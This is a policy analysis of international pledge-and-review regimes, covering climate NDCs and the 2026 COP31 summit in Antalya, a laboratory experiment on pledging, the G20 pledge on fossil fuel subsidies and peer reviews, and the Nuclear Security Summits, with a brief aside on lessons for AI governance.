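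| Path to 2035 | Cut from 2019 | Emissions in 2035 (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Current plans | 6% | 52 |
| Current plans, including conditional parts | 9% | 51 |
| Below 2°C | 37% | 35 |
| 1.5°C | 60% | 22 |

The conditional parts of the plans, which rich and poor countries often argue about, would close very little of this gap. Analysts using other methods are also pessimistic. The UN Environment Programme found that the plans deliver at most a third of the cuts needed by 2035, according to Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C*.

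The International Energy Agency looked at the plans of more than 130 countries and found that they do not imply faster yearly emissions cuts than the previous round of pledges, which set targets for 2030. The new pledges do go further on paper, since a 2035 target is normally lower than a 2030 target, but a country can reach a lower target just by continuing to cut emissions at the same speed for another five years.

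Climate Action Tracker, an independent monitoring group, reached a similar conclusion during COP31. It projected 2.6°C of warming by the end of the century if countries keep all their promises, the same as in 2024 and 2025 despite the new plans, according to Daily Sabah's *Report warns world headed for 'irrecoverable' climate overshoot*. The group found that projected warming fell by a full degree in the first five years after the Paris Agreement, but that progress and setbacks had cancelled each other out since.

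A more hopeful estimate in the 2026 synthesis report is 1.7 to 2.3°C of warming. It assumes that governments also meet their long-term targets, most of which promise net zero emissions around 2050. Governments can make these promises without giving up much today, and most of the ministers who made them will have left office long before then.

### A laboratory test of pledge-and-review

These figures cannot show what would have happened without the Paris Agreement's reviews. Barrett and Dannenberg compared groups with and without a review in a laboratory experiment at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, where 195 students played a game for real money in groups of five.

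Each student received 20 poker chips, which they could keep or give to their group of five. Five chips were black, worth €0.10 each, and stood for cheap ways of cutting emissions. The other 15 were red, worth €1 each, and stood for expensive ways. Every chip given, black or red, paid each member €0.05. If the group gave 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, each member was certain to lose €20, which stood for catastrophic climate change. Each chip beyond 50 reduced the probability of that loss by two percentage points, to zero at 100.

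A student who gives a red chip beyond the fiftieth loses €1 and gets back €0.45 on average, with €0.05 from the payment and €0.40 from the lower risk (2 per cent of €20). The five members together gain €2.25. The group is better off if everyone gives, even though each student is better off keeping the chip. Governments face a similar problem with expensive emission cuts.

Each student in the game proposed a target for the group, and the middle proposal became the target. Each then pledged a number of chips and gave chips in two stages. Targets and pledges were not binding, and everyone could see everyone else's choices after each step. In three of the four versions, the students also graded one another from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), as in German schools, and saw the average grades. The grades did not affect the money. Students gave them after the pledges in one version, between the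 two stages of giving in another, and after all the giving in the third.

Reviews made students promise more. When the grading came after the pledges or at the end, students proposed group targets about 13 chips higher than the 79 proposed without a review. Pledges were also higher in all three review versions, though the statistical evidence for this was weaker. Students' actual contributions changed much less. When the review came after the pledges or halfway through, Barrett and Dannenberg could not distinguish contributions from those in groups without a review.

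The version with grades at the end had the largest effect. Groups in it gave 19 per cent more, about 69 chips instead of 58. This lowered the average risk of catastrophe from 84 to 62 per cent, a substantial improvement for the players. But each version had only nine or ten groups, their contributions varied widely, and a difference this large could have arisen by chance about one time in nine.

The review raised targets much more than it raised giving. With other factors held constant, each student pledged about one extra chip for every five that the group added to its target, then gave about one extra chip for every three extra pledged. Students also gave more when they expected others to give more, and high pledges raised those expectations. The review affected giving only by raising targets, which in turn raised pledges and expectations.

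The grades show that students noticed the difference between pledges and contributions. When they had only pledges to go on, they gave better grades to people who pledged more. Halfway through the game, only actual contributions affected the grades. At the end, among people who had contributed the same amount, students gave worse grades to those who had pledged more, because they had fallen further short of what they had promised.

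A few uncooperative players could greatly reduce a group's total, because other members cut their own contributions once they saw someone holding back. In the six groups that gave 50 chips or fewer, an average of 1.7 of the five members had given no more than five of their 20 chips in the first stage, compared with 0.1 in the 11 most successful groups.

Like the 2025 round, the experiment produced more on paper than in practice. But the students could win at most €38.50, answered to no voters or industries, and could compare pledges exactly because every pledge was in chips. They also played only one real round after practice, so the experiment cannot show whether a disappointing review improves conduct in the next cycle, which is the purpose of the Paris Agreement's timetable. Most of these differences seem to make cooperation easier in the laboratory than among 194 governments. Barrett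 and Dannenberg found no sign that pledge-and-review did harm, and recommended combining it with other agreements, such as treaties on particular gases.

In *Pledge-and-review in the laboratory*, Lippert and Tremewan (2021) got a more encouraging result by giving the reviewers more power. Their players worked in pairs, and pledges took effect only if both partners voted to accept them. If one partner pledged all 12 units of her money and the other pledged only 6, a no vote by the first would cost her 1.5 units and her partner 7.5, so a low pledge was risky. Pairs did better with the vote in every version of the game. In the simplest version, the improvement lasted through all 20 rounds, whereas cooperation in games of this kind usually declines.

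Governments had something like this vote in 2015, when each could look at the others' plans before deciding whether to join the Paris Agreement. They did not have it in 2025, because they were already members and none could send back another's NDC.

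## COP31 in Antalya: a failed summit text and a process that continued

COP31 opened in Antalya on 9 November 2026 and was due to end on Friday 20 November. It ended that Sunday, more than 44 hours late, making it the longest climate conference so far. Governments rejected the Antalya Pact, the political text that the presidency had hoped would sum up the summit. But they adopted dozens of other decisions and already knew when and where they would meet next.

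### Choosing a host and a president

The Western European and Others Group was due to host in 2026, and its members had to agree on one candidate. Two members, Türkiye and Australia, wanted the conference and were still competing for it when COP30 met in Belém in November 2025. By then African governments had endorsed Ethiopia for 2027, according to a Reuters report carried by Channel Africa, so COP32 had an agreed candidate before COP31 did.

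Türkiye and Australia settled the contest by dividing the roles. *Whose COP Is It Anyway?* (The Global Observatory, 2026) explains that host and president are separate roles under the UNFCCC's rules. Türkiye provided the venue, and its environment minister, Murat Kurum, presided. Australia's climate and energy minister, Chris Bowen, led the negotiations, which is normally the president's main task. Türkiye also ran the action agenda, a collection of voluntary initiatives by governments, companies and cities outside the treaty talks, and appointed the "climate champion" who promotes it, according to C2ES, an American think tank.

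The arrangement worried some observers from the start. *Kicking climate can down the road amid fears of another weak summit* (Dinakar, 2025) quoted Ümit Şahin of the Istanbul Policy Centre, who asked whether disagreements between the two countries would make the habitually late COPs even later.

Separating the roles of host and president could still be useful, because few countries can afford to host. Yvo de Boer, a former head of the climate secretariat, and Benito Müller argue in *Quo Vadis COP.31?* that COPs have grown so large that the poorest and most vulnerable countries don't offer to host them, and so lose the chance to preside. In Antalya the UN-run negotiating area had 124,611 registered participants, and Türkiye deployed 50,000 law enforcement officers, according to Daily Sabah. A small country could preside over a conference held elsewhere, as Fiji did in Bonn in 2017.

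### What a presidency controls

The secretariat drafts the provisional agenda in agreement with the president, under rule 9 of the draft rules in UNFCCC (1996). Rule 10 limits their choice by requiring the agenda to include, as appropriate, items arising from the Convention, items an earlier session decided to include, unfinished items, and anything a party proposes before the secretariat circulates the provisional agenda. A president who dislikes a subject can still bargain over it when governments adopt the agenda on the opening day.

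In Antalya, the African Group wanted to add three subjects to the agenda: tripling finance for adapting to climate change, a dialogue on trade, and money for the Green Climate Fund, which pays for projects in developing countries. The presidency proposed dropping the first two and discussing the fund under an existing item, according to Down To Earth's *COP31 adopts climate finance work programme*. The compromise gave developing countries a separate item on climate finance, which the EU had opposed. India accepted the agenda but regretted losing the item on adaptation finance.

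Unfinished items return to the next session's agenda under rule 16. Power Shift Africa's *What Is Rule 16 of the UNFCCC?* describes how this works in the two subsidiary bodies that prepare decisions for the COP. If negotiators have made progress on a draft, they can forward it to the COP for ministers to finish. If they reach no outcome, rule 16 postpones the matter.

Rule 16 covers only agenda items and does not commit anyone to the wording that negotiators had reached. The presidency had proposed the Antalya Pact in addition to the agenda items, so the rule does not seem to bring back the pact itself. Governments that want to revive parts of it will have to do so under other agenda items or persuade Ethiopia to seek a new text.

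### Why the Antalya Pact failed

The pact consisted of two draft cover decisions. More than 130 countries wanted them to restate the Dubai commitment to transition away from fossil fuels, while Saudi Arabia and Russia resisted stronger language, according to Hindustan Times' *No deal*. Bowen said afterwards that some parties had insisted on mentioning fossil fuels and others had threatened to veto any text that did. Hindustan Times' *What next after COP31* reported that an earlier draft used the term six times. The final draft did not use it and instead recalled the Dubai outcome "in its entirety".

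Türkiye and Australia hurriedly brought the EU and Saudi Arabia together on Saturday after threats of a walkout, but the two sides could not agree. The next day Ireland's climate minister, Darragh O'Brien, speaking for the EU, refused to endorse a text that left out the main cause of climate change. Panama, the Marshall Islands, Vanuatu and Belize also rejected it, according to Prothom Alo's *COP31 fails to agree climate deal in chaotic finale*. The British negotiator, Kate Hughes, said the text moved governments backwards on the science.

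Countries also disagreed about carbon capture, which traps carbon dioxide before it reaches the air. The draft included an ambition to expand it to billions of tonnes by 2035. Panama's negotiator, Ana Aguilar, objected to this emphasis and said the text weakened earlier commitments. Opponents feared that oil and gas producers would use the technology to justify further extraction. Mohammad Ayoub of Saudi Arabia, speaking for the Arab Group, replied that countries should be free to choose from all available solutions.

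Developing countries also complained about money. The draft repeated the call to at least triple adaptation finance by 2035 but gave no baseline, so no one could say what sum it implied. An earlier draft had included $120 billion a year. The Mail & Guardian reported that the Ghanaian minister Zanetor Agyeman-Rawlings, speaking for the African Group, said a commitment without a baseline "cannot be called finance". India, speaking for the Like-Minded Developing Countries, complained that the draft acknowledged the effect of past emissions but did not say whose they were. India still said its group was ready to move forward, so not every country that disliked the text opposed it outright.

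Accounts of who caused the breakdown differ. Anonymous sources in the presidency told reporters that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels based on earlier COP decisions, and that the EU then objected to provisions on trade, according to Hürriyet Daily News. These sources worked for the host, which had an obvious interest in shifting the blame. The EU publicly blamed the missing reference to fossil fuels. Both accounts could be partly true, because the indirect mention of Dubai may have been acceptable to Saudi Arabia but too vague for the EU.

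Climate Home News linked the summit's failure to the way Türkiye and Australia ran it, according to UA.News' *UN seeks to influence COP presidency strategies after COP31*. Kate Logan of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Indian environment magazine Down To Earth that the process was disorganised and the geopolitics were difficult. But governments had already failed to agree on emission cuts and adaptation funding in Bonn in June, when many diplomats complained of weakened trust, according to Carbon Brief's *Bonn climate talks* (2026). The split presidency probably made a difficult negotiation worse but did not create the deadlock, since a single president would have faced the same veto threats.

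A president has some discretion over what counts as consensus. At COP30, André Corrêa do Lago of Brazil declared decisions adopted, and when Colombia, Panama and Uruguay protested, he offered to note their concerns in the report. Down To Earth's *COP30* reports that he had to suspend the meeting for a while. Kurum had less discretion in Antalya, where the EU and several other parties had rejected the whole text in the hall. He declared that there was no consensus and said he would not propose another draft.

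### What governments adopted anyway

Daily Sabah reported 46 decisions, and Hürriyet Daily News reported agreement on 36 agenda items. These figures are compatible because one agenda item can produce several decisions, and one subject can require decisions from more than one treaty body. The 46 decisions came from the three bodies that met in Antalya, one each for the Convention, the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. This probably explains the difference, though neither newspaper fully reconciled the figures.

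Neither count gives any idea of how important the decisions were. Hürriyet Daily News, the Mail & Guardian, Down To Earth (2026) and Libnanews reported these results on the main subjects:

| Subject | What governments adopted | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation Fund | A move from the Kyoto Protocol to the Paris Agreement, with a new 17-member board | How to reach the fund's target of at least $1.2 billion for 2026–29 |
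| Measuring adaptation | A task force to develop 59 indicators of progress | The baseline for tripling adaptation finance |
| Climate finance | Rules for a two-year work programme, with reviews in November 2027 and November 2028 | The programme's scope; no new funding |
| Help for workers and communities that depend on fossil fuels | A three-year extension of the existing programme | The functions and governance of a new support mechanism |
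| Technology | The UN Environment Programme as host of the Climate Technology Centre for five years | Funding for an estimated budget of $106.2 million |
| Emission cuts | No decision on the Mitigation Work Programme | Whether to extend the programme |
| Side effects of climate policies | No decision on the forum that discusses them | The forum's further work |

The Mitigation Work Programme is the series of talks on how to cut emissions faster. Saudi Arabia and Russia objected to the draft decision on it, according to the Centre for Science and Environment, a think tank in Delhi. Governments made progress on several institutions for finance and adaptation but failed to agree on the programme closest to the treaty's central purpose.

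Even on adaptation, governments raised little new money. Moving the Adaptation Fund resolved a long-standing disagreement, but new pledges came to about $50 million, or 4 per cent of its four-year target. These results also depend heavily on later meetings. The decision on finance invites written comments by 28 February 2027 and provides for workshops and reports, but it does not oblige any government to pay more.

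### Türkiye's electrification goal

Türkiye's clearest contribution to COP31 was "35 by 35", a goal for electricity to supply 35 per cent of the world's final energy by 2035. Final energy is the energy that reaches users, such as petrol for a car or power for a heat pump. Türkiye had announced the goal by the end of the June talks in Bonn, where the EU promised only to consider it, according to The Brussels Times' *Climate talks reveal pledges and action gap ahead of crucial COP31*. By the end of the summit, about 80 countries supported it, and European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen had endorsed electrification in her speech, according to Centrum.cz's *Klimatická konference COP31 ztroskotala. Shodu ve třech oblastech ale přece jen přinesla*.

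The presidency also put the goal into the Antalya Pact, which would have given it the backing of all parties. When the pact failed, the goal remained only in the voluntary action agenda. Countries that support the goal have made a political promise but have no treaty duty to report on it, and a later presidency can choose another theme.

The goal itself also has a weakness. Switching from a diesel car to an electric one cuts emissions most when the electricity is clean, but about a third of the world's electricity comes from coal and another fifth from gas. A draft of 19 November linked the goal to tripling renewable energy capacity and improving energy efficiency faster, but the presidency's final draft dropped this explicit link.

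Türkiye may still influence the next conference. During COP31, Bowen discussed how to advance the electrification agenda with Gedion Timothewos, the Ethiopian foreign minister who will preside over COP32. Ethiopia can choose whether to take up the electrification goal, but rule 16 automatically puts the unfinished mitigation programme on the COP32 agenda.

### Copenhagen and the next meeting

COP31 was the first COP since Copenhagen in 2009 at which governments did not formally adopt a cover decision. In Copenhagen, a smaller group of leaders negotiated a political accord, but several countries objected and the conference only took note of it. Governments adopted much of its content a year later in Cancún. The Antalya Pact has no comparable status, and Kurum ended the summit without arranging further talks on it.

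The failure in Copenhagen was more serious than the one in Antalya because governments were trying to settle what should follow the first round of Kyoto targets. In 2026 the Paris Agreement remained in force, with its own timetable for pledges and reviews. The second global stocktake will finish at COP33 in November 2028 whether or not governments agree on the text they rejected in Antalya.

Governments can next formally take up the disputes in Bonn in June 2027, five months before COP32 opens in Addis Ababa. They have completed a failed summit there before. When talks on the rules for the Kyoto Protocol collapsed in The Hague in November 2000, they suspended COP6, then resumed it in Bonn the following July and reached a deal. Governments closed COP31 instead of suspending it, so any agreement they prepare in Bonn in 2027 will still have to be adopted at COP32.

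### Whether a permanent process preserves failure

A permanent institution can guarantee another meeting without making agreement more likely. John Verdieck of The Nature Conservancy, an American conservation group, said it took almost 30 years to get an explicit reference to fossil fuels into a final COP text, according to allAfrica's *No Antalya Pact, but Some Signs of Progress Emerge From COP31*. In Dubai in 2023, governments went further and agreed to transition away from fossil fuels, but COP30's cover decision did not mention them, and COP31 had no cover decision. Governments that benefit from delay can attend every session, keep the subject on the agenda and still prevent a decision.

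The consensus rule makes this easier. Governments decide by consensus because they have never agreed on a voting rule, as SPREP, the Pacific islands' environmental organisation, explains in its guide to the talks. According to an early UNFCCC document, the main obstacle to adopting the rules of procedure was rule 42, on the majorities needed for decisions of substance. In practice, governments would need consensus to adopt a voting rule. Zhu reports in *Proposals on decision-making process and UNFCCC amendments referred to COP 23* that in 2016 they again postponed a proposal on decision-making that was already several years old.

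Delay can also affect the review of pledges. Saudi Arabia, India and Kenya tried to postpone the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's next major reports, which dozens of other countries want in time for the 2028 stocktake. The UNFCCC's calendar can guarantee that the stocktake takes place, but governments may have to carry it out without the latest scientific assessment.

Jared Perlo, then a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, wrote *After Paris* (2025) just after the Paris AI summit. He warned diplomats working on AI that governments had needed 21 COPs to reach the Paris Agreement, whose central promises on emissions are not binding. He argued that AI develops much faster than the climate changes, so governments should begin serious talks on binding, enforceable agreements at the next summit, without waiting for scientists to agree on the risks. He added that even an unsigned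 draft would be useful if a severe danger suddenly became clear. The next summit, in New Delhi, produced no binding agreement.

The climate record supports Perlo's warning about speed better than it supports his remedy. The Kyoto Protocol was binding, and he describes how it failed after the United States refused to ratify it. He blames negotiators for misjudging what American politicians would accept, and a stricter treaty can make that problem worse. He also acknowledges that the comparison with AI is imperfect, since a few countries control the most advanced systems. An AI agreement might therefore need fewer governments than a climate agreement, but the two that matter most, the United States and China, are rivals.

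Supporters of the UN process can point to disputes that governments settled because they kept returning to them. Governments failed to agree on rules for international carbon markets in Madrid in 2019, adopted them in Glasgow in 2021, and added further guidance in Antalya. They adopted the adaptation indicators in Belém and had a plan for testing and improving them a year later. Reporting on adaptation and finance advanced even though the headline negotiations failed. If a series of unconnected hosts had run the summits, progress on each of these subjects would have depended on the next government's interest in it.

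Simon Stiell, who heads the UN climate secretariat, says that without climate cooperation the world would be heading for well over 4°C of warming, instead of about 2.6°C if governments keep all their current promises, according to ABC Color's *ONU Cambio Climático anuncia medidas para fortalecer el multilateralismo climático* (2026). Some of that improvement probably comes from cheaper technology. Stiell also says that more than 90 per cent of new renewable projects produce electricity more cheaply than fossil fuels, which gives governments a reason to build them with or without a treaty. But policies that governments adopted partly because of the climate talks helped create the market for this technology, so the two causes are hard to separate.

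On 3 December, less than two weeks after the summit, Stiell proposed changes, in effect admitting that the permanent staff had not provided enough continuity. He wants the outgoing, current and incoming presidencies to follow a multi-year strategy instead of treating each COP as a separate event. His staff would advise them on negotiating strategy and suggest compromises, according to Down To Earth's *After COP31 failure, UN climate chief calls for overhaul of climate diplomacy*. This would be a more active role than the cautious one Busch described in 2009. Stiell said governments would keep the power to decide, so Saudi Arabia or the EU could still block a text in Addis Ababa.

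## The G20 pledge on fossil fuel subsidies: peer review under rotating presidencies

In September 2009 the leaders of the Group of Twenty (G20), a forum of large economies, met in Pittsburgh and promised to phase out inefficient fossil fuel subsidies. Many of the governments that made this pledge also made NDCs, but the G20 has no treaty and no secretariat. The pledge therefore shows roughly how a climate promise fares without a permanent institution. The comparison with the NDCs is inexact because the G20 has far fewer members than the UN climate treaty, and because ending a subsidy can immediately raise voters' fuel bills.

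### A forum without its own staff

One member holds the G20 presidency each year, and its officials chair the meetings, choose the priorities and host the leaders' summit. Members settle the order well ahead, and by the end of 2025 they had agreed on the United States for 2026, the United Kingdom for 2027 and South Korea for 2028. The previous, current and next presidents form a troika, an arrangement that Velasco and colleagues recommend for the AI summits. The three governments brief each other and pass on unfinished work, but they have no joint budget and cannot overrule the president.

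A troika also works only if its members are willing to talk to each other. South Africa was due to be in the 2026 troika as the previous host. But the United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit in November 2025, and days later Donald Trump announced that he would not invite South Africa to the next one.

The G20 borrows staff from other organisations for technical work. On subsidies, it has relied mainly on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly rich countries, with help from the International Energy Agency (IEA) and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). These bodies have their own members, budgets and governing boards, so they keep working when the G20 presidency changes.

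### A pledge with no date and no definition

G20 leaders promised to phase out fossil fuel subsidies "over the medium term" but never said when that would end. Their statement cited research on the benefits of eliminating the subsidies by 2020, according to *G-20 leaders announce fossil-fuel subsidy phase-out, though details lacking*, a report from the Canadian think tank IISD. The leaders did not adopt that year as a deadline.

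G20 leaders also left "inefficient" undefined. Farmers in many countries pay less tax on diesel than motorists do, which a finance ministry might call wasteful and an agriculture ministry might call essential. Even the total depends on the definition. In 2023 the Netherlands, which is not a G20 member, raised its estimate of its fossil fuel subsidies from €4.5 billion to between €39.7 billion and €46.4 billion, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Fossil fuel subsidy phase-out stalls as states hide behind international coordination*.

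At first the G20 followed up quickly. In January 2010 it set up a group of energy experts from all its members, and governments began to review their own subsidies and draw up national strategies, according to the White House. But each government decided which of its subsidies were inefficient, and several, including Japan and the United Kingdom, reported that they had none.

Leaders repeated the pledge at Hangzhou in 2016, with a reminder about "the need to support the poor", and again in Rome, Bali and New Delhi between 2021 and 2023. The reminder gives governments a respectable reason to keep a subsidy, though subsidies are an inefficient way to help poor households. *Underpriced and Overused*, a 2025 IMF working paper by Black, Celniak and colleagues, estimates that the poorest fifth of households receive 8 cents of every dollar spent on holding fuel prices below cost.

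G20 members did not always carry out the pledge they repeated. The G20 Research Group's *2016 G20 Hangzhou Summit Interim Compliance Report* (2017), from the University of Toronto, scored each member from −1 for no compliance to +1 for full compliance. Sixteen members scored −1, and the other four (Argentina, China, Mexico and Russia) scored 0 for partial compliance. The report covered only about seven months, a short time to judge a medium-term promise.

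More recently the G20 has failed to restate the pledge, according to *Fossil fuel subsidies after 2025* (2026), a commentary from the Transition Pathway Initiative, a research centre that assesses climate policy for investors. The G20 has no equivalent of the climate talks' rule 16 on unfinished items, so a subject can disappear if the president doesn't want it or one member objects.

In 2016 the leaders of the G7, a smaller group of rich countries that all belong to the G20, set the deadline that the G20 pledge lacked, promising to end inefficient subsidies by 2025. Clean Energy Wire reports that their combined subsidies rose from $71 billion in 2016 to $282 billion in 2023. After 2024 the G7 dropped the promise from its communiqués. Canada, Germany and Italy had each set a national deadline of 2025, and all three let it pass without setting another. A deadline alone was evidently not enough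 to end the subsidies, although the G7 also let governments decide which subsidies were inefficient.

### How China and the United States reviewed each other

In February 2013 the G20's finance ministers said they would develop a framework for voluntary peer reviews. A G20 working group proposed the procedure. That December, China and the United States announced that they would review each other and invited the OECD to chair, according to the OECD (2018).

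Each government first wrote a report on its own subsidies, and a panel then reviewed the report. China's panel came from the United States, Germany, Indonesia, the IMF and the OECD, and the American panel came from China, Germany, Mexico and the OECD. The panels examined the subsidies each government proposed to phase out and any others the review group agreed to add. Each group could decide how to publish its findings, according to IISD's *Building on Momentum*. China and the United States released both the self-reports and the reviews in September 2016, the month of the Hangzhou summit.

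The American review identified more than $8 billion of inefficient subsidies, and the Chinese review identified nine subsidies worth $14.5 billion, according to *US-China Peer Reviews* by NRDC, an American environmental group. China included a timeline for reforming several of its subsidies. China Dialogue's *Fossil Fuel Subsidies Reform in China* calls the timeline the country's first roadmap for reform and says the review made Chinese policy more transparent.

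Many of the American subsidies were tax breaks written into law, so only Congress could end them. The panel could help officials identify subsidies, but it had no influence over legislators. The Obama administration had asked Congress for years to repeal the main tax breaks for oil and gas companies, without success. Four months after the review came out, Donald Trump took office, and his administration had no interest in repeal.

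The G20 panels discussed individual policies and whether governments should keep them. In this respect they went further than expert reviewers under the Paris Agreement, who may not assess whether an NDC is adequate. Governments probably allowed the G20 panels to do this because they had volunteered for review, helped choose the reviewers, and written the first draft themselves.

### Six reviews in ten years

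Germany and Mexico published their reviews in November 2017, and Indonesia and Italy followed in 2019. By October of that year, only six countries had finished, according to an OECD brochure (2019). Argentina and Canada had promised in June 2018 to review each other. Their reviews were still outstanding in July 2023, when Canada published its own guidelines for deciding which subsidies were inefficient.

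The first pair of peer reviews took almost three years from announcement to publication. Two more pairs followed within the next three years, and then the process stalled with most members still unreviewed. The G20 had no set order for reviewing countries, so each new pair needed two more volunteers.

Holding the presidency seems to have encouraged countries to volunteer for review. China and Germany each published a review in the year they held the presidency, and Argentina announced its review in the year it presided. Three cases are too few to rule out coincidence, but a host has a good reason to volunteer, since it wants its summit to produce something. That reason is gone a year later, and a promised review can go unfinished, as Argentina's did.

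It is also unclear how much the reviews changed policy. Indonesia ended most of its petrol subsidies at the start of 2015, when oil was cheap, four years before it published its review. Germany and Italy completed reviews but still missed the G7 deadline. In 2026 Germany cut taxes on petrol and diesel for two months.

### Borrowing staff from a club of rich countries

The OECD chaired the reviews and did what it called secretariat work for them. The six reviews covered more than 100 policies. The book chapter *OECD and Fossil Fuel Subsidies* reports that OECD staff knew much more about the subject than the participating governments, and that having them as chairs helped countries share good practice. It also describes the OECD's published briefs on individual countries' subsidies as potentially controversial because the subject is sensitive.

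Eight G20 countries do not belong to the OECD: Argentina, Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. They have no vote on its budget or leadership, so an OECD assessment can look to them like rich countries judging poorer ones. This complaint has been loudest over tax, where the OECD also ran negotiations for the G20. In November 2023 the UN General Assembly voted 125 to 48 to start work on a UN tax convention, after African governments argued that developing countries had too little say in the OECD's talks.

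China and Indonesia accepted the OECD as chair of their fossil fuel subsidy reviews, although neither was a member. This was easier because the reviews were voluntary, so a government that distrusted the OECD could decline to take part. Six countries completed a review. India, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa were not among them, but neither were several OECD members, including Japan and the United Kingdom.

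The greatest damage to the OECD's records came when the United States, a member, asked the OECD to remove US data from further reporting on fossil fuel support. The OECD (2025) also removed the US figures for earlier years, so its database no longer covers the country that hosted the Pittsburgh summit.

### Why falling subsidies don't show that the pledge worked

The OECD and the IEA add up support for fossil fuels in 82 economies. Their total fell from $1,031 billion in 2023 to $916 billion in 2024, according to the OECD's *Government support for fossil fuels remains high despite a 10% decline* (2025). Most of the fall probably came from cheaper energy and the end of emergency measures rather than from progress towards the Pittsburgh pledge.

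The total has two main parts. The OECD puts direct payments and tax breaks at $370.8 billion for 2024. The IEA estimates price support at about $545 billion by comparing what consumers pay with a market price. IEA's *Energy subsidies* calls this the price-gap method.

Suppose a government fixes petrol at 60 cents a litre when the market price is 80 cents, a subsidy of 20 cents. The subsidy halves if the market price falls to 70 cents and doubles if it rises to 100 cents, even though the government has not changed its policy.

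Emergency measures, many of them temporary from the start, add to these swings. Governments spent $163.9 billion on them in 2022, during the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, then $88.6 billion in 2023 and $57.7 billion in 2024, according to the OECD. The 2024 drop accounts for about $31 billion of that year's $115 billion fall in total support.

Tax breaks are also hard to compare between countries. If one country taxes diesel at 50 cents a litre but charges farmers 20, the OECD's method records a tax break of 30 cents. A country that charges everyone 20 cents has no tax break to record, even though most people there pay less tax on diesel. Governments that publish detailed budgets can also appear to give more support because the OECD can find more of it. The OECD does not judge which measures are inefficient, so its total does not separate out the subsidies the G20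 promised to end.

Different editions of the data don't match either. The OECD's *Cost of support measures for fossil fuels decreased sharply in 2023* (2024), whose data still included the United States, put support at $1.6 trillion in 2022 and $1.1 trillion in 2023. Black and colleagues estimate only $725 billion for 2024, even though they cover 170 countries. Their figure is lower partly because they count only the cost of selling fuel below what it costs to supply.

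The Transition Pathway Initiative found that subsidies were about the same in 2024 as in 2015. They had fallen somewhat by 2020, almost doubled in 2021 and peaked in 2022. In 2026, the war involving Iran disrupted oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz, and prices rose again. The UN Development Programme estimated in September that subsidies could pass $1 trillion for the year, according to Nairametrics' *Global fossil-fuel subsidies may top $1 trillion in 2026* (2026). Fickling's *Who's really keeping fossil fuels alive?* reports that they could reach $1.43 trillion if oil averaged $110 a barrel over the whole year.

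These swings make it unfair to blame the pledge for the rise in 2022 or to credit it with the fall afterwards. Without the pledge, subsidies might have been even higher. But if governments had made lasting reforms on the scale they promised in 2009, they would have had fewer price controls when energy prices rose.

### What the G20 supplied and what it left to the president

| Function | What the G20 had | Main weakness |
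|---|---|---|
| Next date | A leaders' summit every year | No due date for reviews or for ending subsidies |
| Next host | An order of presidencies agreed years ahead | Each president chooses new priorities |
| Unfinished business | The troika and working groups | No rule to keep the pledge on the agenda |
| Public register | The OECD's database of support measures | A government can have its data removed |
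| Common format | A review procedure from a working group | Each review group chose which extra measures to cover |
| Adding up | OECD and IEA totals | No agreed definition of "inefficient" |
| Staff between meetings | Experts from the OECD, IEA and IMF | They answer to their own members |

The borrowed staff did the technical work well enough that the G20 hardly needed its own secretariat to do it. They maintained the database under every president, including those with little interest in subsidies. But they could not choose the next country for review or put the pledge back into a communiqué. Those decisions required a willing president and the agreement of the other members, and the troika gave the outgoing president no way to insist on either.

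A smaller group has since tried stricter rules. The Coalition on Phasing Out Fossil Fuel Incentives Including Subsidies (COFFIS), which the Netherlands launched at COP28 in 2023, has 17 members and a secretariat. Members promise to publish a list of their subsidies within a year of joining and a plan to end them within two. Clean Energy Wire reported in 2026 that only the Netherlands had produced a plan, out of the 11 original members it counted. A civil society group that tracks the coalition found no route to phase-out for 87 per cent of Dutch subsidies. Most members have not filed a plan on time, even with clear deadlines and a secretariat.

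Another promise has had better results with less organisation. In Glasgow in 2021, 39 countries and institutions signed a statement promising to stop financing most fossil fuel projects abroad by the end of 2022. The campaign group Oil Change International says this financing has since fallen by about three quarters, to $6.1 billion a year, although Italy and the United States broke the promise. The signatories had a specific activity to stop and a deadline, and their task was easier than the G20's because cutting off a gas project in another country does not raise the price of petrol at home.

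## The Nuclear Security Summits, 2010–2016: pledges without a secretariat

In a speech in Prague in April 2009, Barack Obama called nuclear terrorism the most immediate and extreme threat to global security and proposed a worldwide effort to secure all vulnerable nuclear material within four years. In April 2010 he hosted the first Nuclear Security Summit in Washington, with leaders and officials from 46 other countries. Three more followed, in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington in 2016. The series had no treaty and no secretariat, yet governments kept most of their 2010 promises before the Seoul summit. The summits stopped after 2016, and much of the activity around them faded.

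### A narrow subject and a small network

The summits aimed to keep terrorists from getting highly enriched uranium (HEU) or plutonium, the essential ingredients of a nuclear bomb. Terrorists probably can't make either, so the best protection is to guard or remove what already exists. Some of the HEU was in civilian research reactors, many of which can run on low-enriched uranium, which can't be used in a bomb. The summits covered only civilian material, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Summit at a Glance*, leaving out the larger military stocks. They also left arguments about disarmament to other forums.

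Each government appointed a "sherpa", a senior official who prepared its leader and negotiated the results. The White House's *The Nuclear Security Summits* (2016) credits this close-knit network with much of the series' success. The sherpas met between summits, worked on the final statements months in advance, and sought partners for joint pledges. Laura Holgate, one of the American sherpas, worked on nuclear security at the White House from 2009 to 2016, through all four summits. The network did much of the drafting and planning that a secretariat would do, but each sherpa answered to one government and had no authority to check another's pledges.

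### House gifts and gift baskets

The leaders adopted each summit's communiqué by consensus, which left it full of qualifications such as "as appropriate". The organisers therefore also encouraged each leader to bring a "house gift", a specific action that their country would take or had recently taken. In Seoul, governments added "gift baskets", joint promises that any group of countries could make. Between 3 and 35 countries signed each basket, and no one else had to approve it. More than half of the 14 baskets in The Hague updated earlier ones from Seoul, often with a report on progress and new steps for 2016.

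Governments were less willing to accept rules for reporting. Before the Seoul summit they rejected a common template, and some objected to reporting on non-binding promises at all. Even so, more than 90 per cent of participants published progress reports in 2012 and 2014, according to *The Nuclear Security Summit* (Cann, Davenport and Parker, 2016). The reports varied widely in quality, but publishing them at all was a change for many governments, which had treated almost any information about nuclear security as secret before the summits.

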